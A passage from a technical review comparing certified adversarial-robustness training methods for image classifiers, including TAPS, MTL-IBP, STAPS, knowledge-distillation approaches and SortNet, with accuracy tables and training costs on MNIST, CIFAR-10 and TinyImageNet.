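| MTL-IBP | 99.18% / 98.37% | 98.74% / 93.90% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

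TAPS has the highest certified accuracy on MNIST at both radii, but by small margins. Over three random seeds, its mean at radius 0.3 was 93.90%, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the mean for IBP was 93.82%. In the published figures, TAPS led IBP by half a point, so most of that lead came from poor tuning of IBP. At radius 0.1, the TAPS mean of 98.50% is 0.08 points above SABR's, which is about twice the standard deviation of either method but only eight test images.

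On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP and STAPS have the highest certified accuracy. Their means over three seeds were 64.00% and 63.96%, so neither is clearly better on this measure, but MTL-IBP has about 2 points more natural accuracy. TAPS is about 3 points behind in certified accuracy and is the only method whose retuned network has lower certified accuracy than the published one at this radius.

At 8/255, all methods except CROWN-IBP are within 0.3 points of each other in certified accuracy. Averaging over three seeds changes their order, with STAPS highest at 35.32% and TAPS lowest of the five at 34.89%. Natural accuracy varies much more. MTL-IBP is almost 6 points above IBP, while TAPS is above IBP by only about a quarter of that.

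MTL-IBP has its largest lead on TinyImageNet, where it beats STAPS by more than 5 points in both natural and certified accuracy. STAPS barely outperforms CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020 that uses no attacks.

Some of MTL-IBP's lead on TinyImageNet probably comes from how the team chose the settings. They kept the published box sizes for SABR and STAPS or made them larger, giving boxes with 0.4 and 0.6 times the radius of the full ball, respectively. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, SABR used a ratio of only 0.004 and reached 41.13% natural and 26.46% certified accuracy, about the same as MTL-IBP in that paper. Other settings differed too, but the large improvement suggests that STAPS might also do much better with a tiny box, though nobody appears to have published that experiment.

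The six methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, each network has between 605 and 636 uncertified test images, and 452 of these are common to all six. If the failures were independent, we would expect none in common to all six. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than half of the test images are uncertified on all six networks. Whether an image is certified therefore depends more on its difficulty than on the training method.

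### Why a weighted sum does so well

MTL-IBP attacks only the input, so it needs no split, no gradient connector and no separate attack for each class. Its main advantage is probably α, the kind of single adjustable parameter that De Palma and colleagues consider essential to a good loss. In the toy network with two inputs, the PGD loss is 0.05, the interval loss is 2.13, and the TAPS loss with one attacked ReLU layer is 0.31. Adjusting α can give MTL-IBP any loss between 0.05 and 2.13, including 0.31 when α is about 0.13, while moving the split point in TAPS gives only a few values.

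TAPS can also adjust the weight w continuously, but this does not loosen the boxes before the cut. In the original experiments, neither raising w on TinyImageNet nor attacking every ReLU layer on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 brought TAPS up to MTL-IBP's natural accuracy. TAPS may be unable to regularise weakly enough for small radii without other changes.

The benchmark networks for 2/255 fit this explanation. IBP alone certifies 0.62% of samples on the MTL-IBP network and 28.22% on the TAPS network. Up to 3.42% of the MTL-IBP network's neurons are unstable, about twice the share in the TAPS network. MTL-IBP's interval loss, with a weight of 0.01, is therefore enough to make the network certifiable by MN-BaB without forcing its interval bounds to be tight. The MTL-IBP network has 67.69% adversarial accuracy, 3.3 points above its certified accuracy. For TAPS, that gap is 1.4 points, so a stronger verifier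 could increase MTL-IBP's lead.

Estimating the worst-case loss precisely also seems to matter less than the argument for TAPS implies. Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP did best with a single attack step in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and that more steps lowered certified accuracy. One PGD step usually gives a worse estimate of the maximum loss than ten, so if precision mattered most, one step should have given worse results.

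Another possible advantage is that MTL-IBP's attack finds only allowed inputs, so the network uses no capacity to classify spurious points. No published experiment separates this effect from the effect of overall regularisation strength.

### What training costs

By the benchmark's cost formulas, MTL-IBP with its usual single attack step needs only three times as much computation as ordinary training, and CROWN-IBP needs four times as much. The cost of TAPS varies too much with the split and the number of classes for a single figure, so measured times are a better guide. In hours, they were:

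| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 56 |
| SABR | 5.0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 11.4 | 31 |
| TAPS | 10.6 | 2.0 | 31 | 9.2 | 78 |
| STAPS | 6.9 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 92 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 6.1 | 42 |

(The hardware differs between columns, but not within them.)

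TAPS takes between 1.3 and almost 6 times as long to train as MTL-IBP, depending on the setting. The ratio is largest on MNIST at 0.1, where TAPS attacks three ReLU layers, and is about 3 at 2/255, where TAPS attacks five. At 2/255, TAPS still trains faster than COLT's original code, even though TAPS uses a larger network.

TAPS compares better when certification time is included. At 2/255, certifying the TAPS network took about 31 hours, compared with 75 for MTL-IBP and 83 for STAPS. Training and certification together took 61 hours for TAPS, 85 for MTL-IBP and 96 for STAPS. TAPS is therefore faster overall for a single network that will be certified on a whole test set, but its slow training is a serious disadvantage when someone has to train many networks to find good settings.

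### Learning from a robust teacher

Two papers from 2026 improve certified training with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both, the teacher is a CNN7 network trained against attacks. Such teachers are accurate but almost impossible to certify, so the student also trains on interval bounds.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which compares a student network with its teacher at the last hidden layer. Like TAPS, CC-Dist computes a box at a hidden layer, but it does not search this box with an attack. For each neuron, it shrinks the student's IBP interval over the whole ball towards the student's value on an adversarial input. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the shrunken interval.

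Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's adversarial value is 0.8 and its IBP interval is [0, 2]. Shrinking the interval toward the adversarial value by half gives [0.4, 1.4], whose farther end is 0.6 from the teacher's value, so the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. Shrinking the original interval to a hundredth of its width gives [0.792, 0.812] and a penalty of about 0.04. CC-Dist adds this penalty to the loss of CC-IBP, a method closely related to MTL-IBP that averages the logit differences instead of the losses. The same coefficient controls both the averaging and the shrinking.

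Over six runs, distillation raised certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 26.45% to 27.61% on TinyImageNet, and natural accuracy by about 2 points in both settings. At 8/255 it raised natural accuracy by a point but did not clearly change certified accuracy. The paper also adds distillation to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R, but not to TAPS or STAPS. Even without distillation, IBP-R reached 41.10% natural and 25.95% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, well above the benchmark results for TAPS and STAPS.

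AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead trains the student to match the teacher's output. Given an adversarial input, the student learns to produce the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered image. The total loss is a weighted sum of this distillation loss and the interval loss, as in MTL-IBP. The teacher's probabilities also give the student a finite target, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the difference between the correct logit and the others grows. If the teacher assigns 0.9 to the correct class and 0.05 to another, the best difference between the student's two logits is ln 18, or about 2.9.

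This table compares both methods with the benchmark results for STAPS and MTL-IBP. The CC-Dist figures are means over six runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
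| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

On MNIST, AD-CERT has 98.53% certified accuracy at 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3. These results are only one and three test images better than TAPS, respectively, so TAPS remains level with the newest methods on this dataset. The AD-CERT paper reports the better of the TAPS and STAPS results from *CTBENCH*, without retraining either method.

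The papers use different verifiers, but this probably matters little because the verifiers are all recent. When Mao and colleagues certified the same networks with MN-BaB and with OVAL, the verifier used for CC-Dist, the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

Training settings have a much larger effect. The AD-CERT team also trained CC-Dist in their own setup, using the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist reached 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255, more than 4 points below its published result, while AD-CERT reached 65.20%. The comparison controls for the teacher, the code and the verifier, but the settings favor AD-CERT. The 5.4-point lead is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods would compare if each used its best settings.

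### Comparing whole ranges of settings

Kaulen and colleagues search for each method's Pareto front rather than a single best network. The Pareto front is the set of networks for which neither natural nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. For each method and benchmark, an automatic optimiser tries 300 combinations of settings. Fast incomplete verifiers estimate certified accuracy for each combination, and a complete verifier then checks a selection of the best networks.

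The study covers IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, with additional results for two methods related to MTL-IBP. It leaves out TAPS and STAPS, although the team used CTRAIN, which includes TAPS. Repeating their search for TAPS at 2/255 would take more than a year on one graphics card, because it would require 300 training runs of 31 hours each.

In nearly every case, the new fronts contain networks with higher natural and certified accuracy than the published ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR gained more than a point in both, and CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points of natural accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about 2 points in both. SABR tended to give the best networks for high natural accuracy at these small radii, while MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy.

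These results make the *CTBENCH* rankings less certain, including the near-tie between STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255. SABR and MTL-IBP have since improved with a wider search, and STAPS might too, since it uses the same kind of small box as SABR. Until STAPS gets an equally thorough search, its published results are best read as a lower limit on what it can achieve.

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and they differ modestly. IBP and CROWN-IBP give the best networks at the high end of natural accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled, which matches the near-tie at this radius in *CTBENCH*.

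### Robustness from the architecture

SortNet, a different kind of network that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the best certified accuracy at 8/255. It reaches 40.39%, more than 4 points above any of the ReLU networks, with 54.84% natural accuracy. Its layers make the whole network 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, which means no output can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate.

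This property makes certification simple. If every pixel changes by at most ε, each logit also changes by at most ε. The correct class can lose at most ε and a wrong class can gain at most ε, so the prediction is safe whenever the correct class leads by more than 2ε. The architecture guarantees this bound on the logits for any weights, so training only has to make the lead large enough.

The same restriction seems to reduce accuracy too much at small radii. SortNet has 56.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about the same as CROWN-IBP, and 18.18% on TinyImageNet, lower than any method in the benchmark. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. If so, a better split point or a more accurate latent attack would not be enough for TAPS to match SortNet at that radius.
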